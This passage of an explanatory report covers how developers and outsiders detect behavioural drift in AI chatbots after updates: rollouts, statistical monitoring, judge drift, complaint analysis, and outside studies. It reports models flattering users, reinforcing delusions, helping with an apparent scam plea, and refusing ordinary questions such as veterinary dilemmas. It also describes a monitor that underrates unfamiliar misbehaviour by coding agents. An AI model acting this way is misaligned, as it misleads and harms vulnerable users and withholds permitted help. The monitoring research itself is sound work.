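As in a replay, averages can hide harm to small groups. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. If a new version doubled the rate of bad replies to these users from 5% to 10%, the rate across all conversations would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. A direct comparison would need about 430 of these conversations from each version, and a developer would have to search about 130,000 conversations per version to find them.

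Ratings may be especially misleading for this group. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Ratings were above average even where users had come to believe something false. They were below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgment, and these users often expressed regret.

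The same study shows why a simultaneous control group matters. The share of rated conversations with this potential increased from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The study could not establish whether the new models were responsible, because the people using Claude and choosing to rate it may also have changed. If Anthropic had randomly kept some users on the earlier models, it could have separated the two explanations.

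### Early access and staged release in practice

Since 2025, developers have promised or described several kinds of limited release. One is the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback. Volunteers can describe what feels wrong, which gives developers more detail than a thumbs-down. But they are not a random sample, and they may differ from people who come to ChatGPT in distress.

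Anthropic lets selected customers test some models before launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes how companies including Harvey, Shopify and Lovable tried Claude Opus 4.6 on their hardest problems during this period, and says their assessments shape the version Anthropic ships. This testing is a good way to find faults in professional work, but it is less likely to reveal a change in how the model treats, for example, someone asking about a divorce.

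In spring 2026, Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts and soak periods for its coding product, according to InfoQ (2026). A soak period is the minimum time a change must run before its rollout continues.

That minimum matters because a staged rollout limits harm only if each stage lasts long enough for someone to notice a fault. OpenAI's April 2025 update had already reached every user by the time the company concluded that it was faulty.

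### Release quickly or hold back

Developers disagree, sometimes within the same document, about how much doubt should stop a release. One view is that they should release quickly and roll back if something goes wrong. OpenAI argues that its evaluations can't predict everything and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. Offline test results can also differ from results in real use, as OpenAI's did on self-harm for an everyday ChatGPT model in 2026. Google advises teams to ship software as quickly as they can while meeting their reliability targets. When releases are frequent, each contains fewer changes, which makes a fault easier to trace and undo. Delaying a release also leaves users with the old version's faults for longer.

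The opposing view is that a developer should block a release when experienced testers have doubts, even ones they can't quantify, as OpenAI promised to do in the same account. The main argument for this is that people suffer the harm before anyone detects it. Google's approach gives each service an "error budget", the amount of failure allowed over a period. This works for failed page loads, which people can retry, but it is a poor fit for bad advice to someone in a crisis, since good answers to other people don't make up for it.

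Nubank first tests each candidate on simulated customers because, as *Screen Before You Serve* warns, live experiments expose customers to failures that can erode their trust. The bank then uses live tests to settle small or ambiguous differences.

Fast release is easiest to justify when use would quickly reveal a fault and people could easily recover from it, as with the goblins. It is much harder to justify when the fault might be flattery, dependence or deference, because users may enjoy the change and never complain. A vague suspicion of one of these is a good reason to delay a minor release by at least a few days, so that the developer can write prompts that test for it, or replay real conversations and grade the responses for it, before deciding.

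### What a rollback can't undo

The case for releasing quickly also depends on a rollback returning things to how they were. The technical part alone can take a while, and OpenAI needed 24 hours for GPT-4o. Afterwards, the bad version's replies remain in users' open conversations and perhaps in the product's memory. The restored version may match the tone of those replies and keep flattering users in those conversations for some time.

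Rolling back a release also doesn't undo what people have already done. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 18 of every 100,000 conversations that users had acted out of line with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

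Users also adapt to a new version. A company may have rewritten its prompts to suit it, and a rollback would then break working software. Other users become attached to the version's manner. Sharma and colleagues describe people who treat the AI as a romantic partner, keep files to preserve its identity between sessions, and become distressed at the prospect of losing it. The longer a version stays in use, the more people a rollback will hurt, which is another reason to catch a shift while few users have it.

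A developer that publishes a model's weights for download can't roll them back. It can withdraw the files and publish a corrected version, but anyone who has a copy of the old one can keep running it, and each organization that hosts the model decides whether and when to replace it. The developer can still run a canary by offering the model on its own servers first and releasing the weights some weeks later.

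## Monitoring after release

Once a rollout is complete, no users remain on the old version to serve as a control group, so the developer can only compare the new version's day-to-day behavior with records of the old one. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the basic procedure: choose a score that reflects the property of interest, estimate how it normally behaves, and raise an alarm when it departs from normal for long enough. For dispositions, it is hard to know what is normal and to find a score that would change if, for example, the model began to flatter people.

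### Turning conversations into a series

The most direct score is the share of replies that show a known fault. Every day the developer draws a random sample of conversations, and a judge model grades one reply in each using fixed instructions, as OpenAI does when it checks its forecasts after a release. A sample of 2,000 replies a day is large enough to track a common fault but not a rare one. According to Anthropic, severe potential to undermine the user's own judgment appeared in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, depending on the kind. At those rates, the sample would include anywhere from about two cases a day to one every five days.

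Counting words takes much less computation, so software can do it on all traffic. On a service that gives 2 million replies a day, a word that appears in 1 of every 10,000 replies turns up about 200 times a day, give or take 14, and a 30% rise would stand out almost at once. The developer doesn't need to choose the words in advance, because software can rank every word by how much its use has grown since the last release. In late 2025, that would have put "goblin" near the top. News also changes what people talk about, so it helps to leave out replies where the user mentioned the word first. Like diff mining, word counts would probably miss growing deference.

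### When to raise an alarm

Suppose 5% of replies normally flatter the user, and an update raises this to 5.5%. With 2,000 graded replies a day, the measured rate varies by about half a point through chance alone, so no single day is likely to look odd. A method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses instead. With rates in percent, the developer calculates each day

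S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + rate_today − 5.25),

where 5.25 is halfway between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. If the measured rates on three days are 5.1, 5.9 and 5.6, the sum goes from 0 to 0.65 to 1.00. While the true rate is 5%, the sum keeps falling back toward zero. After the update it climbs by about a quarter of a point a day.

An alarm threshold of 2.5 detects the update after about ten days on average and gives a false alarm about once every three years. A rule that judged each day separately would take more than six weeks at the same false alarm rate. As in every monitoring scheme, lowering the threshold makes detection faster but false alarms more frequent.

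Repeating an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive can cause many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on streams of judge scores, using the 5% threshold that he describes as the industry's default. The test raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a betting test similar to the one by Richter and colleagues.

Li also found that the scores should be kept separate by topic. When he simulated a mild decline confined to one topic, a test on the pooled scores never detected it, but separate tests for each topic did with the same grading budget.

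### When the judge changes

A diff suite can use one fixed judge, but a monitor may run for years, and the developer will probably want to replace the judge model or revise its instructions. In one of Li's experiments, telling the same judge to grade more strictly lowered most scores by 4 to 15 points out of 100. In another, he replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and most scores rose by 2 to 7 points, enough to hide a real decline of that size.

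His remedy is a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, which he calls anchors. The current judge keeps rescoring them alongside the live traffic. Because the answers and the human scores never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. When the main alarm goes off, the system waits a while and attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm also goes off.

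This method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs when it used 200 anchors and rescored one for every five live answers. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4. It correctly identified the stricter instructions as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The full scheme cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade everything. Li built his streams from existing collections of rated answers, so the method still needs testing on live conversations, where users and topics also change.

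### Rates that move without a release

The alarm calculation above assumed that day-to-day variation comes only from sampling, but in real traffic much of it is genuine change. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates of their listed faults in ChatGPT over the life of each release. Typically, a fault's rate varied more within a single deployment than it changed between one deployment and the next. The largest changes, however, were bigger between deployments than within them. Monitoring should therefore catch a drastic shift but can easily miss a moderate one.

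One cause is that people bring different subjects to the model at different times. Suppose 10% of conversations are about personal troubles, with flattery in 14% of replies, and the rest have a rate of 4%. The overall rate is 5%. If the share of personal conversations grows to 15%, perhaps over a holiday, the overall rate becomes

0.15 × 14% + 0.85 × 4% = 5.5%.

This is the same half-point rise as before, and the alarm would go off just as quickly even though the model had not changed.

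The developer can correct for a known cause like this by weighting each subject according to its old share, which brings the rate in the example back to 5%. For causes nobody has identified, it is better to give this week's messages to the old version as well. If the old version also flatters more than it used to, the users have changed and not the model. The developer can also run the diff suite on the live service as a check, because the suite's prompts stay the same.

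Some of the variation that Williams and colleagues measured may have come from OpenAI's system prompt edits and other adjustments during these deployments, rather than normal variation. The researchers could not separate the effects. The developer should therefore mark every edit, routing change and settings change on the same timeline as the measured rates. Otherwise, the baseline may include a shift that an edit caused, which would make the next shift harder to detect.

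For these reasons, an alarm should normally start an investigation before anyone orders a rollback. Xie lists possible responses, including an audit, human review, and suspension of a single feature.

### Searching for conversations that went badly

Graded samples cover only the faults on the developer's list. In early 2026, OpenAI described a wider search in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). It was based on the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't know what went wrong. Judge models looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then considered whether anything the assistant had done could explain the decline, quoted their evidence, and grouped similar cases.

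These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Some of the faults would be hard to find by grading single replies. In one conversation, the assistant ended eight replies in a row by asking whether it should continue instead of taking the obvious next step, though any one of those questions would have seemed polite. In another, the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user had probably meant only certain cells, and the mistake became clear only when the user reported the lost data.

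Partly by luck, the judges also found a conversation in which the assistant had polished a plea for a gift card, possibly for a romance scam. They flagged it because the plea itself sounded distressed.

To check the method, Sheahan compared the faults that judges found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges found that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions, conversational flow and honesty. These differences were statistically significant and matched what users and OpenAI's release notes had already reported. GPT-5.1 was a minor release, so the result is encouraging. But the researchers knew about the differences beforehand, and a change that produces no public reaction may be much smaller.

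Even if violations are twice as common in conversations where the user's mood declines, searching only those conversations would also miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood declines in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those break the Model Spec, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would then cover less than a tenth of all violations. The method is good for finding leads, but counting what it finds would not give the rate of misbehavior.

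The most important gap in a search for conversations where the user's mood declines is flattery that pleases the user. Someone whose poor business plan is praised extravagantly shows no decline in mood. A release that became more flattering could even reduce the number of such declines and so look like an improvement. A developer could partly cover this gap by also searching for conversations in which the user becomes markedly happier or more certain. Most of those will be harmless, so the judge would have to assess whether the assistant's praise was deserved.

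OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for inspection and not as a target, which avoids repeating its trouble with thumbs-up ratings.

Stronger judges found more of the real faults in Sheahan's tests and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. This is encouraging for the method, but it makes results harder to compare over a long series, because a stronger judge will find more faults even if the model is no worse. Anchors would show whether the judge or the model had changed.

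Monitors are also generally worse at assessing misbehavior that nobody has described to them. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rated such cases as less severe than they were, although it recognized 97.6% of serious cases in a small set of real sessions. The company is adding stages that flag unusual cases for reviewers even when their severity rating is low, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Catching a change in personality will probably require stages like these, because such a change rarely looks severe in any one conversation.

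### Complaints as evidence

Users try a new version on more subjects in its first hour than a test team could in weeks, and they notice things that nobody thought to measure. Their complaints are most useful when they include an example that someone can rerun. After its coding product had problems in spring 2026, Anthropic said it was finally able to find the faults because of the people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples.

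The same case shows why complaints are hard to interpret. The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have cached, and Anthropic believed this was why people reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. An engineer who sorted complaints by subject could have sent those reports to the billing team and missed the connection to the bug.

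Complaints also don't show what most users want. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort in response to complaints, but most users had kept the lower default even after the company made the setting more visible. They may have been content with it, or they may have stayed with it only because people seldom change settings.

Developers can use complaints about older models to test new ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. Such a collection favors questions that older models got wrong, so it can make a new version look better than it is. It also contains no examples of faults that only the new version has.

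### Grief for the old version

Complaints after an update may also express attachment to the model it replaced. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder.

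| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

In both groups, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. The researchers classified language and did not diagnose anyone. Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and the people who post after an unpopular update may not be the ones who posted before it. Both changes were much larger than a typical minor release, so the figures are better evidence that such reactions happen than of how common they would be after a small change in tone.

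In another study by the same group, Replika users said how they would feel about losing various things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that they expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and that only a pet ranked higher. But they didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss than by losing a favorite app or car. This suggests that a satisfaction survey could miss their grief altogether.

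*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people feel they have lost the original companion when an update disrupts several of the features they recognize it by. If this is right, a release that changes humor, warmth and reply length together could cause more distress than the same changes spread over several months. Nobody has tested this on minor releases, and spreading out the changes would make them harder to detect.

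The number of complaints is especially misleading for sycophancy because users become attached to the old model. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the share of negative posts still rose by 13 percentage points. A developer who watched only that number could not tell whether an update had removed a fault or introduced one.

Reading the complaints helps. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest against the same change. According to The Decoder, about 27% expressed attachment to the model, but the main trigger was that OpenAI had taken away people's choice. OpenAI soon temporarily restored GPT-4o.

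A developer can sort complaints by whether users describe a specific behavior, grieve for the old version, or object to how the company made the change. It can then test the described behaviors on both versions. The grief deserves attention as a harm in itself, even when the new model is better. Advance notice or temporary continued access to the old version might reduce it.

### What a developer may read

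All of this depends on access to private conversations. OpenAI's search for declining moods used only conversations from people whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. Sheahan rephrased the published examples and removed direct quotations. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations using what they call a privacy-preserving approach.

Automated grading reduces how much staff have to read, but they still have to check the judge against human labels. In a study of how people use Claude for advice and support, Anthropic compared the model's labels with human raters' only on conversations that users chose to share, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. People who report a bug are probably not typical of people seeking comfort, so a judge could agree with the raters on the shared conversations and be less accurate on the rest. Anchors drawn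 from real conversations have the same limitation, because they must be conversations that staff are allowed to read.

Removing personal details can also distort the measurements. When OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, the new model appeared to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4. The company suspected that its software for removing these details was causing false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models. For instance, if the software replaces a real name with a placeholder, a grader may mistake a correct reference to that person for an invention.

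When monitoring excludes the same kinds of users before and after an update, the comparison still holds for everyone else. Exclusions are a bigger problem when the update mainly affects the excluded users, or when a new privacy setting changes who is included. Business customers whose contracts keep their traffic out of the developer's monitoring have to watch for shifts themselves.

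## Outside tests of hosted models over time

Business customers who have to watch for shifts themselves have much the same access as academic researchers. Both can send prompts to a hosted model, save the answers, and send the same prompts again a month later. They can't see the weights or the system prompt, and they can't replay other users' conversations. Researchers have tested commercial chatbots this way since at least 2023.

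### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI still offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the researchers could question them under the same conditions. The largest changes were in two mathematical tasks:

| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
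|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime or composite? | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| How many numbers in this range are "happy"? | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but it improved at questions that require combining several facts. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

People later disputed whether GPT-4 had lost capability or only changed its behavior. The prompts for the prime-number task told the model to think step by step. The March version did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged about four characters, little more than "No". Without that instruction, the March version was right only 59.6% of the time and the June version 51.0%. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from working through the division, which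 the June version had stopped doing. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite. Half of them were, so it would have scored about 50% without doing any arithmetic.

These figures fit a change in behavior better than a loss of capability, but they don't rule out a loss, because neither prompt got the June version to write out the steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that weaker instruction-following explains many of the changes. In either case, a customer whose software relied on the step-by-step prompt got worse answers. Rewording the prompt might have fixed this, but only if the model still had the ability.

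Tests on only two dates can't show when a change happened or whether it was sudden. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores tended to change suddenly, first between March and April and again between June and July. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Sudden changes separated by stable months suggest separate updates. Some changes didn't last. The score for recognizing emotions rose from 25% to 29% in July but was back to 25% by September.

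### The chat interface and the API

Most outside tests use the API because software can send thousands of prompts through it, but most people talk to ChatGPT through its website or app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues measured how much the difference matters by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways. For the API tests, they used the API names that OpenAI provides for the models in ChatGPT.

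They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania, pseudoscience and similar subjects. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting and suggestible user, as it does in Spiral-Bench. For the website, research assistants copied every message by hand, 560 in all. Two assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. They rated each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the human graders' average total per reply:

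| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All good behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly better through the API, but that difference could be due to chance because there were only 14 conversations per route.

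The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also looked larger through the API than on the website. Through the API, bad behaviors fell by 85% and good ones rose 17-fold. On the website, bad behaviors fell by 69%, and the rise in good ones was small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who tested only the API would have correctly concluded that GPT-5 was better but greatly overstated the improvement for website users.

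Kirgis and colleagues can't tell which part of the product caused the difference. Candidates include the system prompt, safety filters, extra training and the router. At the start of conversations, GPT-4o was more inclined to reinforce delusions through the API than in the product, but the gap narrowed and had closed after about turn 15. This is weak evidence for a system prompt whose influence fades as the conversation grows, and other explanations are possible.

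On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning of conversations and GPT-5 mostly near the end. One assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help for about five turns, then began escalating rapidly around turn 7, so a five-turn test would have rated that conversation as safe.

The graders often disagreed about individual replies. The two assistants' scores correlated at 0.68 for suggestions of outside help but only 0.21 for sycophancy. Averages over hundreds of replies are more reliable, and the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used. A more serious limitation is that the conversations took place in Temporary Chats, which have no memory of earlier sessions. The researchers suspect that such memory can make delusions worse.

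### A reversal under one name

The API name for ChatGPT's version of GPT-5, "gpt-5-chat-latest", is an alias. Spiral-Bench's creator, Samuel Paech, tested it in August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, and Kirgis and colleagues tested it again in early October. They compared the results on the same 14 opening messages, with GPT-5 grading both times. Bad behaviors outweighed good ones roughly tenfold in August, but by October good behaviors outweighed bad ones by a similar factor.

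GPT-4o's API results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal. That October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress. The retraining may explain the reversal, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

If the retraining was responsible, the reversal was an intended improvement. It still made the August result out of date within two months. A careful test from August would have badly misled someone deciding in October whether the model was safe for vulnerable users. A later change could just as easily make the model less safe.

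### Drift under a pinned name

An alias is supposed to move to newer versions of a model, so a change in behavior is more surprising under a name that the provider describes as fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found such a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, a snapshot whose weights Anthropic promises not to change.

Huang was studying how the form of a question affects models' answers to moral dilemmas. He asked whether the model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and he varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. This let him separate the effect of the order from the effect of the wording. He then compared 768 matched trials from June and August 2026:

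| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of answer order, reasoning off | 0.176 | 0.091 |
| Effect of asking "approve" or "oppose", reasoning off | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Average reasoning at the "low" setting | 279 characters | None |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary care | Answered | Refused |

The first two rows give the size of each effect, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. The order effect roughly halved, while the wording effect stayed the same to three decimal places. The order effect estimate is imprecise because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found similar falls of 41% and 48%.

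A tester who always lists "yes" first could mistake a smaller order effect for a change in the model's values. If the order influences the model less than before, its share of "yes" answers will change even though its judgments about the dilemmas haven't. Asking each question with the answers in both orders and averaging the results avoids this.

The loss of reasoning at the low setting could matter more to users. Customers who had chosen low effort expected the model to think briefly before answering, but they were now getting answers without any reasoning. In Kaplan's experiments, a harmful shift measured 30 points with reasoning off and was invisible with it on.

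Huang also ran a null test over time, sending identical prompts to three other models on two occasions to measure how much answers vary when there is no known change to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% of the time after two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved. Each model therefore needs its own baseline, and a count of changed answers is a poor measure of drift.

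Another complication of testing through a coding tool is that the tool adds its own text to each question. At its default settings, Anthropic's command-line client includes a system prompt of 17,766 characters about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. Even at its minimum settings, it adds some text. Huang checked that the added text had stayed the same between June and August, apart from dates and version numbers. Without that check, he could have mistaken the effects of a client update for a change in the model.

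He found no announcement of the changes and could not identify the cause. He recommends recording the date of every test and repeating some of the old questions before combining data from different dates.

### Personality across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Huang's measures concern a narrow set of questions. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer a public toolkit for tracking many traits at once. They sent 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, to a series of models and compared each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. For each of 40 traits, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the answer that showed the trait more, or marked the trait as irrelevant. Their score, called strength, works out as

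strength = (prompts where the model shows the trait more − prompts where it shows it less) / all prompts.

For example, if a model is friendlier than GPT-4o on 210 of the 500 prompts and less friendly on 90, its strength for friendliness is (210 − 90)/500, or 0.24. Like the single score in earlier model-diffing work, this measure can't distinguish a strong difference on a few prompts from a slight one on many.

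The researchers then measured how far each trait moved within a model family by taking the largest difference between any two versions. Averaged over the 40 traits, this difference was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT's traits moved more on average even though only minor releases separated its three models (GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat), and they came out closer together in time than the other families' versions.

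Much of the movement was in length and formatting:

| Trait | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Compliments on the user's question | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Agreement with the user's mistakes | Not among the 30 largest changes | Not among the 30 largest changes | Not among the 30 largest changes |

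Four traits (verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting, and bold and italic text) account for about 40% of ChatGPT's total. Without them, the averages would be about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and just under 0.10 for Claude. ChatGPT would still have changed the most, but by a smaller margin. Length may also have affected some of the remaining traits, since a short answer has less room for compliments or examples.

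GPT-5.1 scored as less friendly than GPT-5-Chat, even though users complained at its launch that it was oddly overfamiliar. Perhaps familiarity and friendliness are different traits, or the judge wrongly rated brief replies as cold. The researchers also tested the models through an API, which may not match the version of ChatGPT that users were complaining about.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether their Gemini judge treated Gemini models differently. They found some effect, but not enough to change the broad pattern. They measured only default personalities, which users can often change. All the new annotations for the study cost just under $150, so outsiders can afford the method.

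The toolkit can also compare models that are no longer available, if someone saved their answers. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download, while Chatbot Arena was testing a different, experimental version. The researchers used answers that Chatbot Arena had published and found that the experimental version was far more enthusiastic (a strength of 0.95) and complimented users far more often (0.92). Its ratings were therefore for a model with a different personality from the public version's.

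### Open models and surveys of values

Models with downloadable weights avoid some of these problems, because anyone can run the old and new versions side by side. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive versions each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It tested truthfulness, social bias and safety, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks.

Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one version to the next. In simulations of models whose true accuracy never changed, chance alone moved scores by 2.2 points. Nearly half of the observed changes were declines. For example, accuracy on the truthfulness benchmark fell from 51% to 25% between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

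Most of these releases were bigger updates than a minor release, and some also made the model larger. The closest to a minor release were the updates to Mistral 7B, which stayed the same size from version 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3. Its scores changed by only 3.7 points on average, not much more than chance would produce. So the study is better evidence for retesting each new generation than for large shifts between minor releases. It also used small models and nonstandard forms of four of its five benchmarks.

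Broader values are harder to track because answers to subjective questions vary so much. For *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using questions based on an international survey of human values. In a related test, they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose an emoji for a social media post. More than half of the posts got inconsistent answers over five attempts, even at a low temperature. The paper therefore describes a model's values as a distribution, with a center and a spread, instead of a single set of scores.

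An outsider could repeat a survey of the model's stated values after each release and check whether the center of the answers moves more between versions than between two runs on the same version. This would show a drift in stated values, but testing whether the model gives different advice to someone with a real problem requires prompts closer to ordinary use.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

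Some statistical tests ask a simpler question, whether an API still gives the same distribution of answers as before. *Model Equality Testing* (2025), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, is about this problem. One general way to test for such a change is to collect several answers to each prompt on two dates and measure how similar they are:

D = (average similarity within the old answers) + (average similarity within the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

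If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and D is close to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for a color, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The old model says "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, and the new one says "blue" 60% and "green" 40%. The average similarity is 0.68 between two old answers, 0.52 between two new answers and 0.56 between an old answer and a new one, so D is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

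To check whether a difference that large could be chance, the tester randomly shuffles the "old" and "new" labels among all the answers and recalculates D. The tester repeats this many times and concludes that the model has changed if the real D is larger than 95% of the recalculated values.

The test needs no judge model or list of traits, so it can pick up a change that nobody anticipated. But it doesn't measure how much the change matters. For example, the old model might answer a prompt about chest pain with "Call an ambulance" 80% of the time and "Wait until morning" 20% of the time. If the new model gives those answers 60% and 40% of the time, D is 0.08, the same as for the colors.

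With enough answers, the test will flag even trivial changes, such as tiny rounding differences on a new kind of chip. It can also miss changes in behavior on subjects that the prompts don't cover. The test is most useful as a cheap first check. A customer could run it every day and, when it flags a change, run a diff suite to find out what changed.

### Causes, access and delay

Outside tests are valuable mainly because the tester doesn't rely on the developer's account of its own product. Other people can also repeat the tests. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone who doubted their interpretation could check it against the same data.

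Finding the cause of a change is much harder from outside. OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward because it had the training data, while Huang could only trace the change he found to something on Anthropic's side. A customer can't repair the fault, but can report the change with examples that the provider can rerun, or move to another snapshot.

Relying on the API is another weakness, since GPT-4o's results differed between the API and the website. Testing the website by hand is slow, which is why Kirgis and colleagues had only 14 conversations for each model and access route. They ask companies to provide API access that behaves as much like the chat product as possible. That access would have to include the router, which outsiders otherwise can't test on a large scale.

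Outside results also tend to arrive late. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in October 2025 and published in 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. Much of the delay comes from analysis and writing, so a customer who only needs a warning can get one sooner by automating the test and keeping the judge fixed. But the customer has to start before anything goes wrong, because someone who begins testing only after noticing odd answers may have no record of how the model used to behave.

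## What developers disclose about minor updates

Outside tests are slow and incomplete, so most people who want to know how a revision changed a model depend on what the developer publishes. The fullest document is usually a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. A minor release may instead get an addendum to an older card, or only a few sentences of release notes. OpenAI used all three in 2025 and 2026, and its disclosures about GPT-5.5 Instant, an everyday model, show how much they differ.

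### The GPT-5.5 Instant card

GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026. (There was no GPT-5.4 Instant.) In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company compares the two on eight kinds of disallowed content. It used its challenging prompts, so failures are much more common than in ordinary use. It ran both models without the product's outer filters and applied McNemar's test to the paired answers. The table shows the share of acceptable answers:

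| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% | 81.0% | No |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | No |
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.5% | 93.4% | No |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 92.7% | 95.7% | No |

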